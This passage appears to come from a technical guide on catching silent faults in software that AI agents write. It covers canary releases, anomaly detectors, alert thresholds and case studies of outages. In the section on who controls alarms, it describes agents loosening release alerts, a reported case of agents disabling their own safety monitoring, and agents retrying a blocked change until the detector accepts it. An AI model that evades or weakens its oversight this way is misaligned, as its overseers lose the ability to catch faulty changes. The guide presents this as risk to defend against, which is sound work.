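People who use a system notice faults that no automated signal covers, though they can take a long time. In Wu's incidents, people looking at the system's output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, while all 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks kept passing through most of the incidents. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. Wu selected incidents that the automated indicators had missed, so the figure doesn't mean that people find 70% of all faults. It also comes from a single system whose main user was its developer.

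Lou and colleagues (2022) found 34 cases in which users explained how they had discovered a silent failure. In all 34, the users had noticed something odd elsewhere, such as an error in a different request or a strange log entry.

Customers are much more likely to report some faults than others. Someone who pays too much will probably complain, but someone who gets an unexpected $4.70 off probably won't, so the discount fault could last for weeks without a single message to customer service.

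Wu set aside half an hour a week to look at the output as a user would, with no coding allowed, and reports that this kept finding more than the automated checks did. Someone at the shop could open ten random orders a day and work out the prices by hand. With one order in 50 wrong, they would find a wrong one every five days on average.

### Which signals catch which faults

In this table, "late" means that the signal appears only after the fault has done most of its damage.

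| Signal | Loud fault | Rare fault | Wrong discount | Renamed field | Memory leak | Data sent outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and crashes | Yes | Weakly | No | Only in the warehouse program | Late | No |
| Delay | Sometimes | No | No | No | Late | Sometimes |
| Memory, processor and cost | No | No | No | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Network, file and data access | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the destination is new |
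| Always-true rules | No | No | Yes | Yes, if a rule covers the format | No | No |
| Old and new outputs | Yes | Yes, with enough traffic | Yes, after removing intended differences | Yes | No | No |
| Reconciled totals | Sometimes | No | Yes, against an independent calculation | Yes | No | No |
| User reports | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | Late | Late | Rarely |

Every signal that reliably catches the wrong discount needs somebody to have stated the price rule correctly.

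Dormant faults have no column because none of these signals shows anything until the rare condition occurs. The shop can create some of those conditions on purpose, for example by making the stand-in payment provider stop responding to copied orders, to see how the order service handles the failure.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

Resource use and delay can sometimes expose a fault that nobody thought to look for. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools widely used on Linux. In early 2024, two of its releases contained a backdoor, hidden code that tampered with logins over SSH, the standard way of controlling a server remotely. The releases came out in late February and on March 9 (Hackaday, *Security Alert*, 2024). Freund, the developer who found the backdoor, made it public on March 29, about five weeks after the first release (*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*,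 2024).

Reviewers reading the project's source code would probably have missed the backdoor. Part of it was only in the packages that the project distributed, and most of the rest was in the public code, disguised as test files. But it slowed logins. On Freund's machine, a failed login took 0.807 seconds with the backdoored library and 0.299 seconds without it. The slow step was a search through tables of function names in the computer's memory.

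Andres Freund found the xz backdoor after he saw login processes using a surprising amount of processor time, even though the login attempts were failing immediately on wrong usernames. He was quieting a machine for speed measurements at the time. He hadn't noticed a delay while logging in, he explained in the online discussion *A backdoor in xz* (andresfreund, 2024), although the usual story is that a slow login gave the backdoor away. He traced the processor time to the compression library, and then remembered an odd warning from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier. He wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences".

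The backdoor could easily have gone undetected. It stayed inactive in some debugging environments, and the second release included an attempt to work around the memory warnings. If the backdoor's search had been faster, there might have been no delay to measure. It also helped that most Linux distributions that had adopted the releases had put them only into pre-release versions, which in effect served as a canary.

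Indirect signals are worth recording because they may be the only trace of something nobody expected, but the shop shouldn't rely on them to catch a harm already on its list. For XZ Utils, the direct check would have been comparing the distributed packages with the public source code, although someone would still have had to sort out the harmless differences.

### Who should write and control the alarms

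The agent that wrote the discount code also wrote its test, and the test passes because both contain the same misreading of the ticket. If the same agent writes the price rule, the alert and the dashboard, they will probably contain that misreading too, so the agent should not be the only author of any of them.

A second agent that works from the ticket rather than the code may help, but Ron and colleagues found that different agents made the same mistakes where a specification was hard or ambiguous. For rules about money, the person who asked for the change should write down what the change means. Here, they only need to write that delivery doesn't count toward the $50.

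Claude helped write both Wu's system and the checks on it. In one incident, 12 tests passed because they used a heading format that the real program never produced, while users received three messages instead of four in production. There was no second system with independently written checks for comparison, so the case can't show how many incidents such checks would have prevented.

Agents also shouldn't have write access to the alarms for their own changes. An agent told to get a change released can do so by fixing the code or by loosening the alert that blocks the release. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The shop can keep its alerts, release tests and dashboards in a separate place with their own permissions.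 Agents can read them and propose additions, which is useful because they have just worked through the code, but somebody else has to approve every edit.

Independent alarms can also be broken. In Wu's system, 67 checks did nothing for months because the program that ran them looked for their code in the wrong field, found nothing and counted each check as a pass. Wu discovered the problem after breaking something on purpose to test a new check, when no alarm went off. The shop can test its price rule the same way, by giving it an invented order with a wrong discount.

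Alarms also need a route to engineers that doesn't depend on what they monitor. When the message gateway in Wu's system went down for nine hours, three alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter suppressed one, another only wrote a warning to a log, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked.

Finally, a monitoring program should only observe. One of Wu's audits also corrected the settings it checked, and a bug caused it to create the same duplicate job three times before Wu made it read-only.

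## Detecting abnormal behavior without too many false alarms

Failed checkouts increase when a release is faulty, but they also increase when a mobile network has a bad hour. Anomaly detection tries to separate the two automatically, in five steps:

1. Choose a baseline, the value a signal should have when nothing is wrong.
2. Measure how far the current value is from the baseline.
3. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.
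4. Find the change, if any, that caused the anomaly.
5. Act, for example by pausing the release or calling an engineer.

Engineers often measure the distance in standard deviations, which show how much a value ordinarily varies:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the current value, μ is the baseline and σ is the standard deviation. The shop's order service normally has about 144 failed requests an hour. If failures occur independently, σ is about the square root of 144, or 12. At full traffic the rare fault adds 72 failures an hour, so z is 6, which is above a typical threshold of 4. In a canary with 5% of the traffic, the baseline is 7.2 failures an hour, σ is about 2.7 and the fault adds 3.6, so z is only 1.3. Real connection failures also come in bursts, which makes σ larger and the fault harder to detect.

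### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the service's own past behavior. Gandalf, which monitors releases in Microsoft's Azure cloud, forecasts the hourly count of each kind of fault from the previous 30 days and treats a count more than four standard deviations from the forecast as an anomaly (Li, Cheng and colleagues, *Gandalf*, 2020). A forecast like this can allow for quiet weekends, but not for an online shop's first big sale, because the past data includes no comparable event.

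Another option is to compare a server with others doing the same job. This works well for finding a server with a failing disk, but it doesn't work when a fault affects all of them, and it misleads when the servers differ. In *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale*, Wang, Chow and colleagues (2025) ran millions of experiments on Meta's servers and found that measurements from two machines varied about as little as those from a single machine only if the two had the same server type, processor design and operating system kernel, were in the same data center region, and had automatic speed boosts turned off.

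For a canary, the best baseline is usually the control, because it handles similar traffic at the same time. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to a widely used release tool, recommends running the control on fresh servers with the old version instead of using servers already in production. Servers that have run for days have full caches, so a new version can look slow beside them only because it has just started.

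Comparing the canary with the control can miss a fault that harms both groups. If the new version locks a database table that the old version also uses, checkout slows down equally on both and the comparison shows no difference. The control also disappears once the release reaches all the traffic, so the shop needs to use its past data as a baseline to detect faults that take longer to appear.

### Why most alarms can be false

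Suppose 1% of the shop's 120 daily changes are bad, and a detector catches 90% of bad changes but also flags 5% of good ones. It produces 1.2 × 0.90 = 1.1 true alarms and 118.8 × 0.05 = 5.9 false alarms a day. Only 15% of the alarms are real, because good changes outnumber bad ones by 99 to one.

The share was also 15% when the shop released 20 changes a day, but the shop then had about one alarm a day instead of seven. Engineers who find nothing wrong in six out of seven alarms will probably stop looking carefully.

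Adding metrics can increase false alarms. If the shop tests 12 independent metrics and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm on a good change is 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%. To keep the total at 5%, each metric's chance must be about 0.43%. Real metrics tend to move together, so the total would usually be somewhat lower than 11%.

The shop can instead require two detectors to agree before raising an alarm. If each catches 90% of bad changes and has a 5% false alarm rate, and they err independently, both will flag 81% of bad changes and 0.25% of good ones. But a burst of traffic can raise software errors and delay together, so a detector watching each one may raise a false alarm at the same time. If the second detector also flags half of the good changes that the first one flags, the combined false alarm rate rises from 0.25% to 2.5%.

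Ranking changes by risk also helps. Suppose the riskiest tenth of changes, such as those to prices or payments, contains half of the bad ones. The shop keeps the detector's original threshold for these 12 changes and raises it for the other 108. At the higher threshold, the detector catches only 60% of bad changes but flags only 0.5% of good ones.

| Arrangement | Bad changes caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
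|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1.08 | 5.9 | 15% |
| Any of 12 metrics, if together they catch 90% | 1.08 | 13.5 | 7% |
| Either of two independent detectors | 1.19 | 11.6 | 9% |
| Both of two independent detectors | 0.97 | 0.3 | 77% |
| Both detectors, with half the false alarms shared | 0.97 | 3.0 | 25% |
| Higher threshold for low-risk changes | 0.90 | 1.1 | 45% |

The table doesn't show that requiring agreement misses faults that appear in only one signal. The wrong discount, for example, appears only in the price rule, so a second detector would never confirm it. *Confidence-Guided Cross-Modal Knowledge Transfer for Multimodal Anomaly Detection in Microservice Systems* (2026), which combines numerical metrics with logs, also reports that the two catch different kinds of anomaly. A violation of the price rule should therefore stop a release without confirmation. Spinnaker has a setting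 that does this by failing the whole canary if one critical metric fails.

The right threshold also depends on what an alarm triggers. A false alarm does little harm if it pauses a release for ten minutes, but more if it wakes an engineer.

### Unusual numbers and undeclared behavior

A value can be unusual without being harmful. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested this on programs that AI agents had written to play games, manage a simulated online service and compile reports. The researchers changed each program's environment and recorded which monitors raised an alarm when the program began to fail. In one game, they made the divers start swimming away from the submarine that had to rescue them.

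| Monitor | Failures missed | Alarms on altered runs where the program still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the agent wrote with the program | 52–64% | 8–23% |
| Monitor that learned from 20 normal runs | 0–18% | 52–69% |
| Alarm when successes fall below half the usual number | 7–9% | 0–11% |

These ranges cover programs that Codex wrote for two games and the simulated service. The learned monitor detected nearly every failure, but it also flagged harmless differences. Counting successes worked better, but it requires a program that can check whether it succeeded. In the report task, the programs couldn't check whether a report was correct, and the learned monitor missed 61% of failures.

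The agents' own checks improved when their instructions explained what the checks were for. When Cao and colleagues told Codex that only a broken check would call it back, its new programs missed 6% of failures in the submarine game, compared with 69% under the standard instructions. Three open models still missed at least 84% in the report task. All these experiments changed the environment, whereas a release changes the program, so the exact rates may not carry over to the shop.

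A monitor can avoid flagging some harmless differences by looking for new kinds of behavior instead of unusually high or low numbers. A behavior profile lists the network connections a service normally makes, the data it accesses, the permissions it uses, and its system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to start another program.

Each change then comes with a statement of what it will add to the profile. The discount change should add nothing, since the order service already reads baskets and prices. If the canary starts reading the customer address table, the shop can stop the release without deciding how many reads are too many.

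Azure's engineers do something similar by hand. They expect servers to restart during one type of operating system update, so they configure Gandalf to give restarts no weight for updates of that type, but still count them for every other release.

Undeclared behavior is a stronger signal than an unusual number because good changes should rarely show it. Suppose, as a guess, that it appears in 20% of bad changes and 0.1% of good ones. The shop would then get 0.24 true and 0.12 false alarms a day, so two-thirds of the alarms would be real. The profile would miss most bad changes, including the wrong discount, which needs no new table or permission, so the shop would still need its other alarms. There seems to be no published test of such profiles on agent-written changes.

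New log messages may be worth adding to the profile. *Enhancing Interpretability in Software Change Management with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model to evaluate software changes and reports that faulty changes produce many log messages that match no known pattern.

The agent can draft the declaration because it has just written the code. But it may declare something the shop doesn't want, so a person should approve any addition involving personal data, payments or new permissions. The profile also has to cover rare jobs. If the shop records it over only two weeks, the month-end report will look like new behavior.

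### When the baseline learns the fault

A 30-day baseline would span 3,600 of the shop's changes. By the end of the month, the service may legitimately use more memory, call the database more often and give larger discounts than the baseline predicts. The detector would then raise alarms on good changes.

A shorter baseline adjusts faster to normal changes in the service, but also to faults. If the shop compares each hour's total discounts with the average of the previous 24 hours, the 3.5% rise from the wrong discount shrinks as wrong orders enter the average. After a day, the detector no longer shows a rise, even though the shop is still losing money.

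*Argos* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience with anomaly detection, says that detectors should adapt to shifting data without human help and raise explainable, reproducible alarms. It uses language models to write detection rules that engineers can inspect. Inspecting the rules makes it easier to notice that a detector has learned the wrong thing, but automatic adaptation still doesn't distinguish an intended shift from a fault.

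Retries can also teach a detector to accept a fault. If the detector learns what is normal from recent releases, and someone keeps resubmitting a change it has blocked, the anomaly starts to look normal and the change eventually passes. An agent instructed to get its change released could retry dozens of times in an afternoon.

The shop can count all retries of one change as a single observation and keep a fixed baseline from a version that passed independent checks. When a change has a declared intended effect, the shop updates the baseline only for the signals that effect should alter. The price rule doesn't have this problem, since it compares each order with the correct discount rather than with recent orders.

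### Gandalf: linking faults to releases

An anomaly during a canary points to the change in the canary, but after full release the cause could be any of several recent changes. Azure had this problem well before agents wrote much code. It had more than 300 releases a day, and about 45% of its clusters (groups of servers) received more than one a day.

Gandalf first sorts error messages into kinds of fault. Then, for each kind of fault and each release, it counts votes and vetoes. A fault that occurs on a server after the release arrived there counts as a vote for blaming the release. A fault in the 72 hours before the release arrived counts as a veto, since the release can't have caused it. The score is:

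score = Σ wᵢ × log((Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1))

B is the number of vetoes, and Pᵢ is the number of votes within period i. The four periods are 1 hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and the whole time since the release, with weights wᵢ of 8, 4, 2 and 1. A period counts only if it has more votes than vetoes.

If 40 servers show a fault within an hour of receiving a release, and two showed it beforehand, the fraction is 39/3 = 13 in all four periods and the score is 15 × log 13. If the 40 faults came two days after the release instead, only the last two periods would count, and the score would be 3 × log 13, a fifth as high. With 40 votes and 45 vetoes, Gandalf would not attribute the faults to the release.

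Gandalf also checks location, and rules out a suspect release unless it can account for at least 80% of the servers with the fault. It selects the remaining release with the highest score as the cause, giving releases less weight as they age. A classifier trained on past cases then determines whether the fault affects enough servers and customers to stop the release. A fast analysis produces a decision in about five minutes, and a slower one covering the past 30 days takes about three hours.

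Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software that runs on customers' host machines. Its alarms there were correct 92.4% of the time, and no bad release caused a high-impact outage. Li and colleagues describe this as 100% recall, meaning no missed failures, but a fault that nobody noticed would not count as a miss.

Gandalf checked more than 1,200 deployments for the services that manage Azure. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two bad deployments. Li and colleagues report a recall of 99.8%, but recall usually means the share of bad deployments caught, which would be 37 out of 39, or 95%. Their figure is close to the share of all deployments, good or bad, that were not misses.

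The false alarm rate matters more here. Gandalf raised two false alarms among roughly 1,160 good deployments, or about 0.2%, far below the 5% in the shop's example. At Gandalf's rates, the shop would get 1.1 true alarms and 0.2 false alarms a day, so about 85% of its alarms would be real.

The location check raised precision (the share of alarms that are correct) by 77%. The shop would benefit less from it, because Azure's releases reach different servers over hours or days, while the shop may put a change on every server within minutes. All its servers would then have the same recent changes, and only timing could distinguish the suspected changes.

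One of Gandalf's misses came from a component that reported generic timeouts instead of specific errors. Agent-written code that catches every error and logs "something went wrong" would cause the same problem. Gandalf also attributed a failure to the wrong release. A faulty update had deleted a folder without causing immediate trouble, and a later update failed when it tried to use the folder.

Engineers can also be wrong about the cause. One team bypassed Gandalf's block on its release because the faults appeared in another component. When Gandalf blocked the release again at the next stage, the team investigated and found that its own change had caused the faults.

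### FBDetect: finding very small slowdowns

Meta's FBDetect looks for increases in resource use that are too small to see on a graph. In *FBDetect*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2024) report about 800 slowdowns and similar regressions a year on one of the company's platforms. About a tenth of these raised processor use by only 0.005% to 0.01%, but together they would have wasted around 4,000 servers.

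The smallest difference that a monitor can reliably detect is proportional to √(σ²/n), where n is the number of measurements and σ² is their variance. Detecting a difference one-tenth as large therefore takes 100 times as many measurements, unless the variance falls. FBDetect reduces the variance by measuring each function separately. An increase equal to 0.005% of a service's processor use is too small to detect in the service's total, but if it comes from a function that normally uses 0.1% of that total, the function's own use has risen by 5%.

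FBDetect measures functions with little overhead by regularly sampling what each program is running. A function that appears in 8 of 100 samples accounts for about 8% of processor use. FBDetect compares recent samples with a baseline of about ten days, then discards increases that go away, follow a daily or weekly pattern, or duplicate another report. It also discards cases where developers have only moved work from one function to another.

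In one month, these filters cut 3.96 million possible shifts on the platform to 217 reports. Developers gave a clear verdict on only 70 reports, and 49 of those 70 were real. Of the 21 false alarms, 15 came from code that had moved between functions. Agents that refactor a lot could produce many more such false alarms.

To find the responsible change, FBDetect checks which recent changes touched the functions that slowed down. It also compares each change's description with the details of the slowdown and looks for other measurements that moved at the same time. It suggested causes for 75 of the 217 reports, and developers confirmed that the real cause was among its top three suggestions for 71 of those. They found only six more causes by hand.

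Yoon and colleagues also examined 61 real slowdowns for which FBDetect hadn't identified a cause. Of these, 28 had no clear single cause, often because developers had added a new feature through many changes. The gradual growth that Tran and colleagues found in AI-generated functions at Google may be equally hard to trace. FBDetect has a separate test for gradual increases, but detecting one doesn't identify a change to undo.

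Meta's recorded incidents suggest that FBDetect misses few large problems. The platform had four performance incidents in 2023, and FBDetect missed none that it could have caught. A search of three years of incidents across the company found one that FBDetect had wrongly filtered out. Smaller problems that it misses would probably never become incidents, so their number is unknown.

The shop could not match this sensitivity because the platform draws its many samples from more than half a million servers. For a billing service with 16 servers, FBDetect's detection limit is 0.5%, even with more frequent sampling and a 14-day baseline.

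### Newer systems

The published results for Gandalf and FBDetect come from 2018 to 2023, before agents wrote most changes. Neither evaluation separates agent-written changes from human-written ones, so the systems' accuracy on agent-written code is unknown.

Meta (2026) reports that FBDetect now catches thousands of regressions a week. After FBDetect traces a regression to a change, a coding agent reads the affected functions and the changed lines, writes a fix and sends it to the original author for review. Previously, teams either rolled back the change or ignored the slowdown. Meta doesn't report how often these alarms are false, and a false alarm now means that an author spends time reviewing an unnecessary fix.

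Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, still has many errors in its performance alerts. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3,912 groups of alerts from May 2023 to May 2024. Engineers had marked 12.5% of the groups as false and had not settled another 31.2%. In 6.8% of the groups, a person had added at least one alert that the automatic system missed. One false alert took an engineer about four working days to investigate.

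Besbes and colleagues then tried 25 detection methods on 174 series of measurements that Mozilla's engineers had labeled by hand. Several methods caught more real shifts than Mozilla's own but raised many more false alarms. Combining methods by vote improved the F1 score by 11%. This score combines the share of real shifts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. These alerts came from repeated performance tests before release, where engineers can rerun a doubtful measurement. The shop can't repeat the same hour of customer activity in production, so it should expect more noise.

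## Estimating how long a fault will go unnoticed

Noise is one cause of delay in detecting a fault, but there are others. Detection latency is the sum of four waits:

1. until something triggers the fault
2. until a runtime signal moves
3. until an alarm fires
4. until someone accepts the alarm as real

More traffic on the new version usually shortens the first two. The third depends on the alert rules, and the fourth largely on how many false alarms the engineers have had lately.

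The delay matters because harm grows with it:

failed requests = p × s × R × T

Here p is the share of requests that fail on the new version, s is the share of traffic that version gets, R is the service's requests per hour, and T is the number of hours from the first failure until the shop stops the fault. T excludes the time between the release and the first failure because a fault does no harm until something triggers it.

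The shop's order service gets 720,000 requests an hour. If the loud fault runs at full traffic for ten minutes, 24,000 requests fail (0.2 × 1 × 720,000 × 1/6). The rare fault causes about as many failures in two weeks.

### Seeing a failure and recognizing a fault

If each request fails with probability p, the chance that n requests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. The rare fault breaks one request in 10,000, so the shop needs 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A canary with 5% of traffic handles 36,000 requests an hour, so it reaches 30,000 in 50 minutes.

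The rule also works in reverse. If n requests produce no failures, the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, applies this to drug trials in which no patient was harmed. It warns that such a trial doesn't prove the drug harmless, and that researchers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. Likewise, an hour of canary traffic without failures rules out rates above one in 12,000, but only for failures the shop can detect and for the kinds of request that arrived in that hour.

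In practice, the canary won't have an hour without failures, because dropped connections and similar problems cause about six in 50 minutes. One more failure among those six tells the shop nothing. It has to show that the canary fails more often than it should. Let b be the background failures per hour on the canary and f the extra failures per hour from the fault. The hours needed are:

T = (1.645 × √b + 0.842 × √(b + f))² / f²

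The 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.842 sets the chance of catching a real fault at 80%. With b = 7.2 and f = 3.6, T is about four hours.

This estimate is optimistic in two ways. First, it assumes that the shop knows the control's failure rate exactly. If the shop has to estimate that rate from a control group as small as the canary, the wait rises to about seven and a half hours. Second, it allows a 5% false alarm rate, which is too high for a shop that releases 120 changes a day. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises the wait to about nine and a half hours, even if the shop knows the control's failure rate exactly.

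For a fault that breaks one request in 10 million, the shop needs 30 million requests to see a single failure, which takes 35 days on the canary or 1.7 days at full traffic. The fault adds fewer than two failures a day to a background of 3,456, so by the formula above, the shop would need about 20 years of full traffic to notice it in error counts. The shop can catch this fault only if the failure looks different from the background, for example because it produces a log message that the old version never wrote.

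A larger canary shortens these waits in proportion. At 25% of traffic, the four-hour test takes 48 minutes, and at full traffic it takes 12. The rare fault breaks about 14 requests before detection whatever the canary's size, because damage and evidence accumulate at the same rate. A small canary therefore protects customers from a rare fault during waits that traffic doesn't shorten, such as the time an engineer takes to read the alarm, but not during the test itself.

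### Checking a canary continuously

The four-hour figure also assumes that the shop runs its test once, at the end. Engineers naturally test sooner, but each test is another chance for random variation to cross the threshold, and testing ten times at even intervals more than triples the false alarm rate.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix kept repeating canary tests that were valid only if run once. Netflix replaced these with sequential tests, which have a margin of error wide enough to hold at every moment of the canary. The team can check the results as often as it likes and stop as soon as the test finds a difference.

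In one Netflix canary, the new version took longer to start playing a film, and the sequential test detected this after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped playback on several kinds of device, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. The old method would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases. These are selected examples from a service with enormous traffic, and Lindon and colleagues note that tests take longer for rarely used devices.

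The wider margin also delays the detection of small differences. By the formulas they use, after 10,000 measurements and with a 1% false alarm rate, the sequential margin is about 1.8 times as wide as the margin of a single test. A difference that only just exceeds the single test's margin would therefore need roughly three times as much data to detect. The shop would find obvious faults much sooner but some rare ones later.

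Traffic also changes during a long test. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes a sequential test that allows for this by comparing counts between versions. If both versions have the same error rate, a canary with 5% of traffic should produce 5% of all errors at any time of day. The rare fault would raise that share to about 7.3%.

### Alerts on how fast the error budget is spent

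Many teams base their alarms on the error budget instead. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter on turning service level objectives into alerts, defines the burn rate as the speed at which a service uses its budget. The shop is allowed to fail 0.1% of requests, so an error rate of 0.1% is a burn rate of 1 and uses the budget in 30 days. An error rate of 1% is a burn rate of 10 and uses it in three days. A total outage uses it in 43 minutes.

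Google suggests these starting points for a service with the shop's objective:

| Burn rate | Measured over | Share of the 30-day budget used | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 2% | Call an engineer |
| 6 | 6 hours | 5% | Call an engineer |
| 3 | 24 hours | 10% | Open a ticket |
| 1 | 3 days | 10% | Open a ticket |

Each alert also checks a shorter period, a twelfth as long, so that it stops soon after the errors stop. The time an alert takes to fire is roughly:

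time to fire = period × alert's burn rate / actual burn rate

Suppose the loud fault reaches a 5% canary and the shop measures errors only across the whole service. The overall error rate is then about 1%, a burn rate of 10. The fast alert never fires because it requires a burn rate of 14.4. The six-hour alert fires after 6 × 6 / 10 = 3.6 hours, or about three and a half with background errors included. By then, around 25,000 requests have failed.

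If the shop has alerts only on the whole service, the canary makes the outcome worse. Had the shop released the fault to everyone at once, the burn rate would have been 200, and the fast alert would have fired in just over four minutes, after about 10,000 failures.

When the shop splits errors by version, the canary has no earlier successful requests to dilute its 20% error rate, so the fast alert fires almost at once. But a single dropped connection among the canary's first 69 requests also pushes the error rate above the threshold. This would cause a false alarm in about 1.4% of releases, or nearly twice a day for the shop. Requiring at least 1,000 requests before the alert can fire prevents almost all of these false alarms but delays the alert by 100 seconds.

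Services with little traffic always have this problem. In Google's example, a service gets 10 requests an hour, and a single failure uses 13.9% of its monthly error budget. Google suggests adding artificial requests or monitoring several related services as one.

The measuring period also has to be no longer than the canary. Google warns against judging a 30-minute canary by errors per hour, because that count can include errors from before the canary began.

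Burn-rate alerts can't replace the other signals. At full traffic, a fault triggers an alert in the table only if it breaks more than about one request in 1,250, so the rare fault and the wrong discount never trigger one.

### Dormant faults

The 3/p rule fails for a dormant fault, because p is zero until the triggering condition occurs. The wait depends on how often that condition occurs rather than on the number of requests. If it occurs at random, once every d days on average, the shop must watch for about 3d days to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If the payment provider stops responding about once a year, for example, the shop would need to watch its new error-handling code for about three years.

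Google's cloud services had a large outage of this kind in June 2025. Willison (2025) quotes the company's incident report. On May 29, Google added a feature that checked customers' quotas, and released it region by region. The faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release. The code failed when someone made such a change on June 12. It had neither proper error handling nor a feature flag. Outage trackers received tens of thousands of reports about Google Cloud, Spotify, Discord and other services, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

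The staged release took the code through every region without testing the broken part. A 13-day soak would not have exposed the fault either. One artificial policy change during the canary would probably have exposed it within minutes.

Heavy load can be a trigger too. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an outage on September 30, 2026. An earlier change had made a shared service slower at handling configuration requests, but the service kept up with requests until a temporary hold on system updates expired and many updates started together. Engineers took nearly three and a half hours to connect the failures to the earlier change.

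On a team that uses agents, the event that triggers a fault may come long after people have forgotten the code. If the shop had released Google's quota feature, about 1,680 other changes would have followed in the 14 days before the feature failed. The engineer on call would have no reason to suspect a change that had caused no visible problems for two weeks.

### How long real faults took

The published accounts of the next three cases don't state whether an agent wrote the faulty code, but the waits would be the same.

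Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which routes web traffic to customers' websites and applications, failed worldwide on October 29, 2025. According to Microsoft's review, reproduced in Pingoru's *Global issue with Azure FrontDoor CDN* (2025), a valid change to a customer's configuration at 15:35 UTC produced data that the servers couldn't handle. Servers took about five minutes to crash after loading the data, but the release system waited only about one minute between stages, so the checks at each stage passed before the fault appeared. The data reached most sites by 15:39, and the first crashes came at 15:41. The system blocked further changes at 15:43, and monitoring alerted engineers at 15:48.

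The alarm took only seven minutes, so faster alerting would have helped little. If the release system had waited six minutes after its first stage, the crash would have occurred there, outside production.

Microsoft has since changed its servers to finish processing a configuration before they report success, so this kind of fault shows within 10 seconds at each stage (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025, *Azure Front Door*). It also lengthened the waits, and a configuration change that used to spread worldwide in 5 to 10 minutes then took about 45 minutes. That delays customers' urgent changes, so making faults appear sooner is the better fix where possible. Microsoft later added a separate process on each server that tries every new configuration before the live system loads it.

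In an outage of Microsoft's AI services in Sweden on September 29, 2026, all four waits had ended within 50 minutes, but engineers took another six hours to find the change responsible. A routine deployment began at 09:38 and cleared some caches at the busiest time of day. Customers saw failures from 10:03, an alert went out at 10:17, and engineers were investigating by 10:28. They reviewed recent deployments at 11:21 but didn't connect the extra traffic with this one until 16:30, half an hour after they had restored the service by other means.

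Faults in quality can take weeks. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traces this to three changes:

| Change | Released | Undone or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to reduce delays | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
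| Instruction to write shorter answers | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

Lower reasoning effort was a deliberate choice that users disliked, so its 34 days include time that Anthropic spent trying to make the setting clearer. The other two were mistakes. The bug got through several human and automated code reviews, tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff.

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't easily tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its staff's own use nor its standard evaluations reproduced the problems. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on April 14, four days after Anthropic had fixed the bug and two days before it released the third change.

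The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a canary shorter than that could not have triggered it. The software blogger paddo (2026) argues more broadly in *The Rollback Is the Product* that showing a change to 5% of users for six hours doesn't help when the problem surfaces only in complaints three weeks later.

That is right if complaints are the only signal, but the bug also made requests miss a cache of earlier work, which software could have measured. Anthropic believes these misses are why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A count of cache misses per session, split by version, might have risen within hours of the first idle sessions.

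The shorter-answers instruction had no such side effect. Anthropic tested it for several weeks without finding a problem, then found a 3% drop on one evaluation after adding more evaluations. Running the original evaluations for longer would probably not have revealed the drop. Anthropic has promised soak periods for changes that might make the model less capable, along with a broader set of evaluations and gradual releases.

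### Setting the soak time

Teams often choose a soak time by habit. In Amazon's guide, quoted in Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code*, typical pipelines wait at least an hour after the first server, 12 hours after the first group of regions and two to four hours after each later group. They also require a minimum amount of traffic, such as 100 requests to a particular function. This minimum ensures the new code has run, but 100 requests without a failure rule out only failure rates above 3%.

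The shop can instead work backwards from the rarest fault it wants to catch before full release:

1. **Choose p.** Divide the failures per day that the shop could tolerate until it found the fault some other way by the requests per day. If it could tolerate 1,728, p is one in 10,000.
2. **Count the right requests.** A fault in placing orders can appear only in orders, and the canary gets 360 of those an hour, compared with 36,000 requests of all kinds.
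3. **Find the number needed.** If the signal has no background, as with a broken price rule, the number is 3/p. If it has one, use the formula for T.
4. **Add the delays.** Include the longest delay between a request and its effect, such as Azure's five minutes, and the time the alarm takes. Google advises that a canary for batch processing should last at least as long as one piece of work.

The table gives the results of the first three steps for several faults, assuming that the shop knows the background rate and that nothing hides the failures.

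| Fault and signal | 5% of traffic | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 request in 10,000, background errors present | 4 hours | 48 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 1 request in 10,000, new log message | 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 1 order in 50, price rule | 25 minutes | 5 minutes | 75 seconds |
| 1 order in 1,000, price rule | 8.3 hours | 1.7 hours | 25 minutes |
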